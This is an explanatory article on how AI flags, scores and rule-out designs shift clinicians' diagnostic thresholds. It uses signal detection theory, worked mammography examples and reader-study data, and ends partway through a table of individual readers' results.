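# How AI assistance shifts clinicians' diagnostic thresholds, and what this does to sensitivity and specificity

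## Diagnostic thresholds, sensitivity and specificity

A diagnostic threshold, or criterion, is the amount of evidence a clinician requires before calling a finding positive or acting on it. Many clinicians now make these decisions using output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a mark on a scan or an estimate of the patient's risk. The output may help them distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones, or it may make them more or less willing to call a finding positive without improving that ability. These two effects have different consequences for patients, and researchers had methods for distinguishing them before medical AI existed.

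Suppose two radiologists read the same screening mammogram, notice the same faint density, and put the chance of cancer at about 3%. One recalls any woman whose chance exceeds 2%, and the other recalls only those above 5%, so they reach opposite decisions about her. They are equally good at reading mammograms and differ only in their thresholds. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the same two thresholds to illustrate the effect over many patients. With the 5% threshold, a radiologist might detect 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly suspect cancer in 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the 2% threshold, those figures might rise to 95 and 50.

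Readers routinely disagree about which women to recall. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, examined breast screening in the English National Health Service, where two readers judge each mammogram independently. Among 86,287 women at their first screen, both readers wanted to recall 5,179, and only one wanted to recall a further 5,542. Different thresholds cannot explain all of these disagreements, since one reader may have missed what the other saw. But readers' habits differ enough that the programme's guidelines recommend pairing readers who recall few women with readers who recall many.

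### Four outcomes and the ROC curve

A positive diagnosis is a true positive if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. A negative diagnosis is a true negative if the patient does not have the disease and a false negative if they do. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease who are true positives, and specificity is the proportion of patients without the disease who are true negatives.

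Sensitivity and specificity are calculated without prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. The overall percentage of correct calls does depend on prevalence, and it can mislead when disease is rare. In the data of Quinn and colleagues, screening detected cancer in 0.83% of women at their first screen, so a reader who recalled nobody would have been right about more than 99% of them. Reporting one sensitivity and one specificity is safer but still incomplete, because the same reader could have produced different values by applying a stricter threshold. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) starts from these limitations, introduces a threshold that can vary, and then presents the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

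The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Each point is an operating point, the pair of rates that one threshold produces. A very strict reader operates near the lower left corner, where both rates are close to zero, and a very lenient one near the upper right, where both are close to one. Changing the threshold moves the reader along the same curve, and only better discrimination, from more skill or better evidence, moves the reader to a higher one.

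The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve's height in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. If a reader views many pairs of cases side by side, one diseased and one healthy in each pair, the AUC is the proportion of pairs in which the reader picks out the diseased case.

Swets and colleagues describe an early computer aid that lifted readers onto a higher ROC curve, an improvement that moving along the old curve could not have achieved. Six general radiologists read 118 mammography cases unaided. Months later they read them again with a checklist of image features and a computed probability of cancer for each case, and their AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-positive rate of 20%, their sensitivity rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept sensitivity at 67% and cut the false-positive rate from 20% to 8%.

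Changes in threshold and changes in discrimination are easy to confuse. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) reports that screening readers became more accurate the longer they had been at work. Better discrimination could explain this, but so could a growing reluctance to recall patients. The ROC curve is almost flat near its upper right end, so a lenient reader who becomes slightly stricter loses very few true positives and avoids many false positives. Overall accuracy then improves even though the reader is no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

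### The signal detection model

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, measures discrimination and threshold separately. Its most common version, the Gaussian equal-variance model, reduces everything the clinician perceives about a case to a single value *x*, the strength of the evidence for disease. The values of *x* follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −d′/2 for healthy cases and +d′/2 for diseased cases. The measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Because the curves overlap, some healthy patients show stronger evidence of disease than some diseased patients, so errors are unavoidable.

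The clinician calls a case positive when *x* exceeds the criterion c. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the two rates are:

sensitivity = Φ(d′/2 − c)

specificity = Φ(d′/2 + c)

At c = 0 the threshold lies midway between the two averages, and sensitivity equals specificity. When c is negative, the clinician leans towards calling cases positive, so a fall in c is a liberal shift and a rise is a conservative one. Because c enters the two formulas with opposite signs, any shift in c that raises one rate lowers the other as long as d′ stays fixed.

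A clinician with d′ = 2 has an AUC of about 0.92. At c = 0, sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(1), or 84.1%. If the threshold falls to c = −0.5, sensitivity rises to Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, and specificity drops to Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. An AI system that only made this clinician more willing to call cases positive would have this effect. A d′ of 2 is realistic for mammography. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) cites a laboratory d′ of 1.9 for radiologists with unlimited viewing time, compared with about 1 after a quarter-second glimpse.

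How good a bargain the shift is depends on prevalence. The table applies the model to 10,000 women of whom 83 have cancer, the rate that screening detected at a first screen in England. (True prevalence is somewhat higher, because screening misses some cancers.)

| Criterion c | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found, of 83 | Healthy women recalled, of 9,917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 57 | about 660 |
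| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 70 | about 1,570 |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 77 | about 3,060 |
| −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 81 | about 4,960 |

Lowering the threshold from c = 0 to c = −0.5 produces about 195 additional false recalls for each additional cancer found. Lowering it further, from −0.5 to −1, produces about 520 for each additional cancer.

The two pairs of rates from the opening example fit the model well. A sensitivity of 80% with 20% false positives implies a d′ of 1.68, and 95% with 50% implies 1.64, so the strict and lenient radiologists are on almost the same curve. Real ROC curves do not always have the symmetrical shape that equal variances produce, but Swets and colleagues report that the departures are usually small.

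Working clinicians' thresholds can vary a great deal. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, gave 216 English general practitioners (GPs) 44 short descriptions of patients who might have lung cancer. Half of the patients were at high enough risk to warrant urgent referral under national guidelines. Without AI, the GPs urgently referred 46.4% of those who warranted it and correctly held back on 77.2% of the others. Their average d′ was 0.77 and their average c was 0.50, a conservative setting. Individual values of c ran from −1.44 to 2.02, with a standard deviation of 0.75. With only 22 cases of each kind per GP, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 in c, so most of the variation in thresholds was real. The standard deviation of d′ was 0.36, which is roughly what sampling error alone would produce.

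The same study shows the problem with failing to distinguish thresholds from skill. Policy researchers had treated a practice as performing well if a high share of its urgently referred patients turned out to have cancer and a high share of its cancer patients had come through urgent referral. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that GPs from practices with a high yield of cancer per referral were no better at discriminating but had higher values of c. They referred fewer doubtful cases, which improves the yield but also means missing more of the patients who need referral.

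Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", and in the GP study the word refers to both d′ and the share of cancer patients whom a practice referred urgently. A liberal shift in threshold raises sensitivity in the medical sense but does not change d′. Here, "sensitivity" always has its medical meaning, and d′ is called "discrimination".

### Where the threshold should lie

No threshold is correct for every setting. The best one depends on how common the disease is and on how much the two kinds of error matter. Let *p* be the probability of disease given everything the clinician knows about the patient. A positive call risks a false positive, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false positive. A negative call risks a false negative, at an expected cost of *p* times the harm of a false negative. Calling positive is therefore the better choice when

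*p* / (1 − *p*) > harm of a false positive / harm of a false negative.

A clinician should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of acting unnecessarily divided by the harm of missing the disease. England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, recommends urgent referral for suspected cancer at a risk of 3%, or odds of 3 to 97. Under this rule, using that threshold means counting a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent referral.

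Swets and colleagues state the same rule in terms of the evidence in a single case. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable such evidence is in a diseased patient than in a healthy one. The clinician should call positive when the likelihood ratio exceeds

S = (share of healthy patients / share of diseased patients) × cost ratio.

Their cost ratio also counts the benefits of correct calls, so it compares everything at stake in getting a healthy patient right with everything at stake in getting a diseased patient right. If a third of patients have the disease and both errors are equally bad, S is 2, and the evidence must favour disease by two to one. If half have it and getting a diseased patient right matters twice as much as getting a healthy one right, S is 1/2.

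In the equal-variance model the likelihood ratio at *x* is e raised to the power d′*x*, so the best criterion is c = ln(S)/d′. With d′ = 2, the best c is 0.35 and −0.35 for the two values of S just given. In screening, 83 cancers in 10,000 women means about 119 healthy women for every one with cancer. A reader who considered a missed cancer and a false recall equally bad should then set c at 2.39, and would find only about 8% of the cancers. For c = 0 to be best, a missed cancer must be about 119 times as bad as a false recall, and for c = −0.5 about 325 times. We therefore cannot tell from sensitivity and specificity alone whether a liberal shift does good or harm. Because d′ is in the denominator, an aid that improves discrimination also moves the best c closer to zero, even if readers weigh the two errors as before.

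The harm from a diagnostic error also changes with medical practice. Swets and colleagues point out that less invasive needle biopsies had made false positives less harmful. Radiologists may therefore have accepted more of them, though Swets and colleagues had no data to check this. Radiologists can also move their thresholds on request. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (2019), five experienced readers recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of a set of 200 cases when given no target. They also read to target recall rates as low as 10%, the Australian standard for a first screen.

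Their free recall rates may have been high because the readers knew that no patient would be affected, probably expected more cancers than in ordinary screening, and had no earlier images to compare. This matters because much of the evidence on AI assistance comes from reader studies, in which clinicians read a fixed set of past cases. Researchers usually enrich these sets with extra cases of disease, because a realistic set would contain very few. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), warns that enrichment will probably alter how readers perform. A threshold measured in a reader study is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in the clinic. The difference between reading the same cases with and without AI is more informative, provided the readers treat both conditions alike.

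### What AI output looks like and when it appears

The simplest output is a flag, which marks a case or a region of an image as suspicious. Other systems show a score for how likely a finding is, or a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* (2026), readers judging skeletal maturity from spine X-rays saw a yes-or-no classification and a heatmap. Software can now also draft the written report. Radiologists who tested *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that interprets CT scans, could copy and edit its draft, and their average self-reported time per scan fell from 26 minutes to 13.

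A flag usually begins as a score. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI tool. The tool gave each finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Someone had to choose that cutoff, and at 30% the same software would have flagged more findings, but each flag would have been weaker evidence. Every flag therefore has a threshold built into it before clinicians apply their own. They may do better to use one threshold for flagged cases and another for unflagged ones. Swets and colleagues had already criticized programs that gave only a yes or no, based on a cutoff that often went unexplained.

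A score is not necessarily a risk percentage. Fogliato and colleagues told their participants that the tool's confidence might not match real frequencies. If a risk percentage is well calibrated, about five in 100 patients with a stated risk of 5% have the disease. A clinician can compare that percentage directly with the risk at which they would act. With an uncalibrated score, they first have to learn how often patients with a score of 60, for example, have the disease.

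AI output can reach clinicians before, during or after their own reading. Triage software provides it before they read the scan. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a system alerted radiologists to suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, though in some cases they had already opened the scan when the alert came. AI can also replace the first of two human readers, as in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), where a radiologist then confirmed, dismissed or added to its marks.

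The FDA distinguishes concurrent devices, whose marks are available at any time while the clinician interprets the image, from second-read devices, which display marks only after the clinician has finished a conventional reading. Marks shown during the reading can affect more than the threshold. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a small pilot study, radiologists who saw boxes drawn on chest X-rays found the lesions sooner and looked at them for longer. They may have been gathering different evidence, which in the model means a change in *x* and possibly in d′.

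Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether clinicians should see AI output before or after making their own diagnosis. In half of the veterinary study, radiologists recorded a provisional answer before the AI output appeared. They agreed with the AI less often than colleagues who saw it from the start, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their answers. Because the AI was more accurate than the participants, ignoring it hurt their performance, but those who saw it from the start also adopted more of its errors and did only marginally better. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025), by contrast, physicians who received AI advice after making their own diagnosis did best, followed by those who saw it alongside the clinical information, and then those without AI. The physicians who diagnosed first engaged more with the AI's reasoning and were better at telling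 good advice from bad. The veterinary radiologists were shown only scores and red triangles, without any reasoning, which may be why so few of them changed their answers after seeing the AI output.

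## How an ideal clinician would change the threshold after seeing AI output

An ideal clinician would treat AI output as one more piece of evidence. They would need less evidence of their own to diagnose disease when the AI output suggests disease, and more when it suggests no disease. If the output is a yes-or-no flag, the single threshold c becomes two conditional thresholds, a lower one for flagged cases and a higher one for unflagged cases. The right distance between them depends on how accurate the AI is and how good the clinician is without it.

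### From one threshold to two

The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease, because each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to them. The clinician's own evidence adds d′*x*, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The AI result adds the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio, LR. This assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's given the truth: among diseased patients, the ones the AI misses look no fainter to the clinician than the rest, and likewise for false alarms among healthy patients. Then

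log-odds of disease = ln(prior odds) + d′*x* + ln(LR).

The clinician should call the case positive when this total exceeds the logarithm of the cost ratio. Solving for *x* gives

threshold on *x* = c − ln(LR)/d′,

where c is the best threshold without AI, ln(S)/d′. For a flag, LR is the AI's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. That is above 1 for any useful system, so a flag lowers the threshold. For a case without a flag, LR is the AI's miss rate divided by its specificity, which is below 1 and raises the threshold. The risk of disease at which the clinician acts is the same in both cases. Only the amount of evidence they must supply themselves has changed.

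This idea comes from research on alarms. Robinson and Sorkin published it in 1985 as the contingent-criterion model of computer-assisted detection. As Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe the model in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, the operator sees the aid's judgement first, then adopts a liberal criterion after a "yes" and a conservative one after a "no". Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed people who oversee automated alarms in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They found that designers' usual choice of cutoff, the one that gives the best detection and false alarm rates for the alarm alone, does not give the best performance for the alarm and its operator together.

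Bartlett and McCarley describe the best criterion in terms of the aid's predictive value, which may be easier to think about in a clinic. In the screening population from the earlier table, a flag from an AI system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises a woman's risk of cancer from 0.83% to about 7%, and no flag lowers it to about 0.09%. A radiologist could read the flagged mammograms as if they came from a clinic where 7% of women have cancer, and the others as if they came from one where fewer than one in 1,000 do. This would give exactly the same thresholds as the formula.

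### A worked example

Suppose a clinician with d′ = 2 uses this AI system and the best threshold without it is c = 0. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a flag and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for no flag. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, and dividing it by d′ gives a shift of 1.10. The threshold should therefore be −1.10 on flagged cases and +1.10 on unflagged ones.

The overall rates are averages over the two groups. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the formula. For sensitivity it is

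Φ(d′/2 − threshold on flagged cases) × AI sensitivity + Φ(d′/2 − threshold on unflagged cases) × (1 − AI sensitivity).

The AI flags 90% of the diseased patients, and the clinician calls 98.2% of those positive. The clinician also catches 46.1% of the 10% that the AI misses, which brings sensitivity to 93.0%. The example is symmetrical, so the clinician overrules 46.1% of the false flags and calls 98.2% of the unflagged healthy patients negative, which makes specificity 93.0% too. Without AI, both rates were 84.1%, and no single threshold could have raised both at once. The AI alone achieves 90% on both.

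A clinician might lower the threshold to −1.10 for flagged cases but keep it at 0 for unflagged ones, perhaps because it feels unsafe to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the AI didn't flag it. Sensitivity then rises to 96.8%, and specificity falls to 80.3%. The table compares these strategies, along with a liberal shift that ignores the content of the AI output, in the same 10,000 women.

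| Strategy | Threshold, flagged | Threshold, unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found, of 83 | Healthy women recalled, of 9,917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 70 | about 1,570 |
| Lower threshold on every case | −0.5 | −0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 77 | about 3,060 |
| Both thresholds move | −1.10 | +1.10 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 77 | about 690 |
| Only the flagged threshold moves | −1.10 | 0 | 96.8% | 80.3% | 80 | about 1,950 |

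Moving only the flagged threshold adds about 36 false recalls for each additional cancer found, compared with 195 for the simple liberal shift. But the clinician is still not using the AI consistently. In an unflagged case with *x* just above 0, the clinician's own evidence is neutral and the AI's favours health by nine to one, yet they call the case positive. They would not accept evidence this weak in a flagged case. Raising the threshold on unflagged cases to +1.10 would miss about three more cancers and avoid about 1,260 false recalls, or roughly 400 for each cancer missed. The clinician should accept this trade, because c = 0 is the best unaided threshold only if a missed cancer is about 119 times as bad as a false recall.

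A clinician who wanted a specificity of 80.3% could get it with higher sensitivity by lowering both ideal thresholds by the same amount, to about −2.04 and +0.16. Sensitivity would then be 97.9%, so the clinician would miss 2.1% of cancers instead of 3.2%.

Overall sensitivity and specificity can obscure how the clinician's threshold has moved. Under the one-sided strategy, the clinician perceives the images as before and moves the threshold only on flagged cases. Yet the overall sensitivity of 96.8% and specificity of 80.3% correspond to a d′ of 2.71 and a c of −0.50, which would suggest that the clinician discriminates better and is more willing to call any case positive. When both thresholds move, d′ rises to 2.95 and c stays at 0, so the overall figures don't reveal that the threshold has moved a long way on every case.

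Separate rates for flagged and unflagged cases are more informative, but they can also mislead. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy in which people tend to agree with the aid will make their thresholds appear to depend on its output. If the clinician in the example settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin, their apparent thresholds would be about −0.80 and +0.80, as if they had shifted in the right directions but by less than the ideal amount. But sensitivity and specificity would each be only 87.1%, worse than the AI alone. The coin tosses would also reduce the clinician's apparent d′ within each group from 2 to about 1.2, whereas someone who really applied two thresholds would keep a d′ of 2 in both.

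### Why some flags should move the threshold more than others

An alert and the absence of an alert need not shift the threshold by the same amount. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through a case in which the user and the aid both have a d′ of 1 and the aid has a liberal cutoff. They treat a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, which puts the user's best unaided threshold at −0.69. An alert should lower it by 0.63, to −1.32, and the absence of an alert should raise it by 1.01, to +0.31. Because the aid raises many alarms, an alert is weak evidence of disease, while the absence of one is strong evidence against it. Most of the aid's benefit therefore comes from cases it does not flag, and a clinician who moved the threshold only on flagged cases would lose much of it.

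Meyer and Kuchar also credit Murrell (1977) with showing that the ideal distance between the two thresholds, measured in log-odds, depends only on the aid. For an AI system with 90% sensitivity and specificity, it is the natural logarithm of 81, or 4.39, whatever the clinician's skill and however they weigh the two errors. Dividing this distance by d′ converts it to the *x* scale, so a less skilled clinician should move the threshold further. In the worked example, a clinician with d′ = 1 would have thresholds of −2.20 and +2.20 and should overrule only about 4% of false flags, whereas the one with d′ = 2 should overrule 46%.

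The weaker clinician also adds very little. With the ideal thresholds, they would reach 90.1% sensitivity and specificity, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Meyer and Kuchar find the same pattern when they calculate the best possible d′ for a range of pairings. Collaboration helps most when the user and the aid are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. If the user's d′ stays at 1 but the aid's is 2, the pair reaches only 2.06, and if the aid's is 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08.

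These are upper limits. A user who moves the thresholds too little performs much as they would alone, so underreacting to an excellent aid can leave the pair worse than the aid by itself. A user who moves them too far performs like the aid, so a good clinician who overreacts to a poor aid can do worse than with no aid. In *Leaving money on the table*, participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

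### From a flag to a score

A flag discards information, because a case that barely passes the AI's cutoff looks the same as one that passes it easily. If clinicians see the underlying score, the two thresholds become a sliding one. Suppose the score *y* follows the same bell-curve model as the clinician's evidence, with its own discrimination d′ₐ. The score then adds d′ₐ*y* to the log-odds, and

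threshold on *x* = c − (d′ₐ/d′) × *y*.

The higher the AI's score, the further it should lower the threshold. The AI in the worked example has a d′ₐ of 2.56. A score of 0.3, just above its cutoff of 0, should lower the threshold by 0.38, while a score of 1.28, the average for a diseased patient, should lower it by 1.64. The flag lowers the threshold by 1.10 in both cases, which is too much for the first patient and too little for the second.

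The same calculation works for a calibrated risk percentage. The likelihood ratio is the odds corresponding to the AI's reported risk divided by the odds before anyone looked at the image. In a screening population with 0.83% prevalence, a reported risk of 7% should lower the threshold by 1.10 for a clinician with d′ = 2. Even a reported risk of 2% should lower it by 0.45, because 2% is more than twice the average woman's risk and is therefore evidence for cancer. A reported risk of 0.2% should raise the threshold by 0.71.

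An ideal clinician who combines two independent sources of graded evidence has a joint discrimination of

√(d′² + d′ₐ²),

a formula that Meyer and Kuchar take from work on combined detectors in the 1960s. In the example it comes to 3.25, which allows 94.8% sensitivity and specificity together, compared with 93.0% for the flag. The score removes about a quarter of the errors that remain with the flag.

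An informative confidence score can even matter more than an AI system's accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) model a person who follows an AI system when its confidence passes a certain point and otherwise relies on their own answer. They use an AUC to measure the AI's metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. According to their formula, a person who is right 70% of the time would reach about 83% accuracy with an AI system that is also right 70% of the time and has a confidence AUC of 0.9. With a system that is right 80% of the time but has a confidence AUC of 0.6, the same person would reach only about 80%. Li and Steyvers also ran an online experiment in which 110 people judged which colour was most common among moving dots, with help from AI systems of varying quality. They observed cases where a less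 accurate system with higher metacognitive sensitivity improved people's accuracy more than a more accurate system did.

People may not use the extra information in a graded judgement. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants did about equally well whether the aid gave a graded judgement or just named a colour, and both groups fell well short of the statistical ideal.

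### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent, which is optimistic when both look at the same image. A small tumour behind dense tissue may be hard for both to detect. Meyer and Kuchar warn that such correlations make the benefit smaller than they estimated. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) tested the effect of correlation by giving a person and an automated alarm independent, partly shared or fully dependent information about the same system. The person and alarm together discriminated less well as their information became more dependent, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

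The loss can be large. Suppose that in the worked example the clinician's evidence and the AI's score have a correlation of 0.5 among diseased patients, and the same among healthy ones. The cancers that the AI fails to flag will now tend to look faint to the clinician too. With thresholds of −1.10 and +1.10, the clinician catches about 14% of them, compared with 46% when the errors were independent. Overall sensitivity and specificity fall from 93.0% to about 90.4%, barely above what the AI achieves alone. Showing the full score does not solve the problem. With a correlation of ρ, the joint discrimination becomes

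√((d′² + d′ₐ² − 2ρd′d′ₐ) / (1 − ρ²)),

which for ρ = 0.5 is 2.69. That allows 91.1% sensitivity and specificity at best, compared with 94.8% for independent evidence. At a correlation of about 0.78, the clinician's reading would add nothing to the score.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains the correlation with a model in which the human and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of cues. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The paper proves that the AI's value to an ideal user falls steadily as the overlap grows. The value also falls as the user becomes more expert, and it rises with the AI's accuracy. It never drops below zero for an ideal user, who can ignore any part of the AI's output that repeats what they already know. Real users may count shared evidence twice, and then an informative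 AI can make their decisions worse.

One of their examples shows how much the value of a second positive result depends on independent errors when a disease is rare. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease, and the physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive result from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. If the AI merely repeats the physician's finding, the chance stays at 6.5%. A physician who treats only when the chance of disease is at least, say, 50% should treat in the first case but not the second, even though the physician sees two positive results in both.

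### Ruling out and ruling in

In some proposed systems, the AI decides some cases alone. In a rule-out design, it classifies cases below its cutoff as negative and nobody reads them. In a rule-in design, it classifies cases above its cutoff as positive without waiting for a radiologist. These designs are the extremes of conditional thresholds, since ruling out is equivalent to an infinitely high threshold on unflagged cases, and ruling in to an infinitely low one on flagged cases.

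*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how each design changes the radiologist's ROC curve. With ruling out, the curve stops at the AI's own operating point, because even a radiologist who recalled every remaining woman could not exceed the AI's sensitivity or its false-positive rate. Used this way, the 90% system from the worked example would cap sensitivity at 90%. With ruling in, the curve starts at the AI's operating point, because those recalls happen whatever the radiologist does. If a system does both, with a false-positive rate of 55% at the rule-out cutoff and 5% at the rule-in cutoff, the radiologist's curve runs only between those two rates. The AI's cutoff therefore limits the operating points a clinician can choose, and a cutoff that is reasonable for a flag may be unacceptable for ruling out.

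Correlated errors have different effects here than they do on an ideal clinician using a score. Suppose the radiologist and the AI each detect 80% of cancers. With ruling out, both must flag a woman for her to be recalled, so they find 64% of cancers if their misses are independent and 80% if they miss the same ones. With ruling in, either can trigger a recall, so independent misses give 96% and identical misses give 80%. Among healthy women, ruling out works best when the two raise false alarms about different women, since few women then receive two, and ruling in works best when they raise them about the same women. Mastrianni and colleagues prove, for a broad class of statistical models, that ruling out benefits from high correlation among diseased cases and low correlation among healthy ones, and that ruling in benefits from the opposite.

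They then measured the correlations in three sets of mammograms. In images from Emory University, the correlation between radiologists' assessments and AI scores was 0.40 for cancers and 0.09 for healthy cases. In a Swedish dataset, CSAW-CC, it was 0.67 and 0.07. In a reader study at Radboud University, it was 0.45 and 0.29 for a radiologist of roughly median performance. The correlation was higher for cancers in all three, which favours ruling out. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the Swedish data contain only yes-or-no recall decisions and the Emory assessments are also coarse, which tends to pull correlations towards zero. The difference is smallest in the Radboud data, where radiologists rated each case from 0 to 100.

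The Swedish data show that ruling out can leave sensitivity almost unchanged under these conditions. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated an AI system that removed about half of the healthy women from the radiologist's list. Among women with the least dense breasts, specificity rose from 88.3% to 95.4% while sensitivity stayed at 81.8%. Sensitivity fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any density group, so nearly all the cancers the AI ruled out were ones the radiologist had missed anyway.

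At Emory, where the AI was less accurate than the radiologists, the result was less favourable. With a cutoff that removed half of the healthy cases, sensitivity fell from 76.3% to 69.7% and specificity rose from 76.8% to 88.2%. As a result, c rose from about 0 to 0.33 and d′ from 1.45 to 1.70, the opposite of the one-sided example. The simulation left every radiologist's decisions unchanged, so the rise in c does not mean that the radiologists became more conservative.

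Mastrianni and colleagues think real radiologists are unlikely to keep their thresholds fixed, because readers adjust when the prevalence of disease changes, and removing AI-negative cases raises the prevalence among the rest. If the 90% system from the worked example ruled out unflagged women and the clinician kept reading at c = 0, they would find 63 of the 83 cancers, seven fewer than without AI, and recall about 160 healthy women. An ideal clinician would lower the threshold to −1.10 for the flagged cases. They would then find 73 cancers and recall about 530 healthy women, which is still only a third of the number recalled without AI.

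## Measuring a threshold shift with signal detection and logistic models

Researchers cannot see a clinician's threshold, so they infer it from the calls the clinician makes. For this they need both sensitivity and specificity, from which two short formulas give d′ and c:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The true positive rate is the sensitivity. The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.841) = 1. For example, a reader with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 64.0% has a false positive rate of 36.0%, which gives z(0.942) = 1.57 and z(0.360) = −0.36. Their difference is d′ = 1.93, and minus half their sum is c = −0.61.

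The formulas fail when a reader makes no errors of one kind, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to the count and one case to the total:

corrected true positive rate = (true positives + 0.5) / (diseased cases + 1)

The same correction applies to the false positive rate, with healthy cases in place of diseased ones, so the corrected rate depends on the number of healthy cases. A reader with no false positives among 22 healthy cases has a corrected rate of 2.2%, and one with none among 109 has a corrected rate of 0.45%. If their sensitivity is the same, the correction alone makes d′ about 0.6 higher and c about 0.3 higher for the reader with the larger set.

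Even without this problem, d′ and c are imprecise in small samples. The variance of z(*p*) is approximately *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*φ²), where *n* is the number of cases and φ is the height of the bell curve at z(*p*). The standard error of d′ is the square root of the sum of the two variances, and the standard error of c is half that. Researchers can also use a bootstrap. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* for six examiners who classified up to 149 lesions of the parotid, a salivary gland. They drew 5,000 new samples from each examiner's cases and recalculated d′ and c each time. The best examiner had a d′ of 2.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.01 to 3.27. Four examiners had a positive c and two had a negative c, but several of the intervals for c included zero. They interpret c as an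 operating point in one set of cases, not as a fixed trait of the examiner.

### Three reader studies

The formulas show different effects of AI in three reader studies. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the average sensitivity and specificity in each paper.

| Study | Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | Without AI | 94.2% | 64.0% | 1.93 | −0.61 |
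| | With AI | 96.3% | 71.6% | 2.36 | −0.61 |
| Children's elbow X-rays, model 2 | Before AI | 83% | 86% | 2.03 | 0.06 |
| | After AI | 85% | 83% | 1.99 | −0.04 |
| Intussusception on X-rays | Without AI | 49.7% | 77.1% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | With AI | 47.6% | 93.0% | 1.42 | 0.77 |

In the breast study, discrimination improved and the average threshold did not change. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, asked six radiologists to read 258 examinations, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read them alone and then, after at least two weeks, with software that drew a box around the lesion and scored its likelihood of malignancy. For each case they decided whether to recall the patient and gave their own score from −100 to +100. Because all six read without AI first, some of the improvement may have come from practice or remembering cases.

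The stable average hides large shifts by individual readers, in opposite directions.

| Reader (years of experience) | d′ without AI | d′ with AI | c without AI | c with AI | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17) | 2.00 | 2.21 | −0.32 | −0.76 | −0.44 |
| 2 (1) | 1.91 | 2.22 | −0.91 | −0.50 | +0.41 |
| 3 (14) | 2.00 | 2.66 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.06 |
| 4 (38) | 2.38 | 2.61 | −0.48 | −0.69 | −0.21 |
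| 5 (1) | 1.64 | 2.28 | −1.05 | −0.86 | +0.19 |
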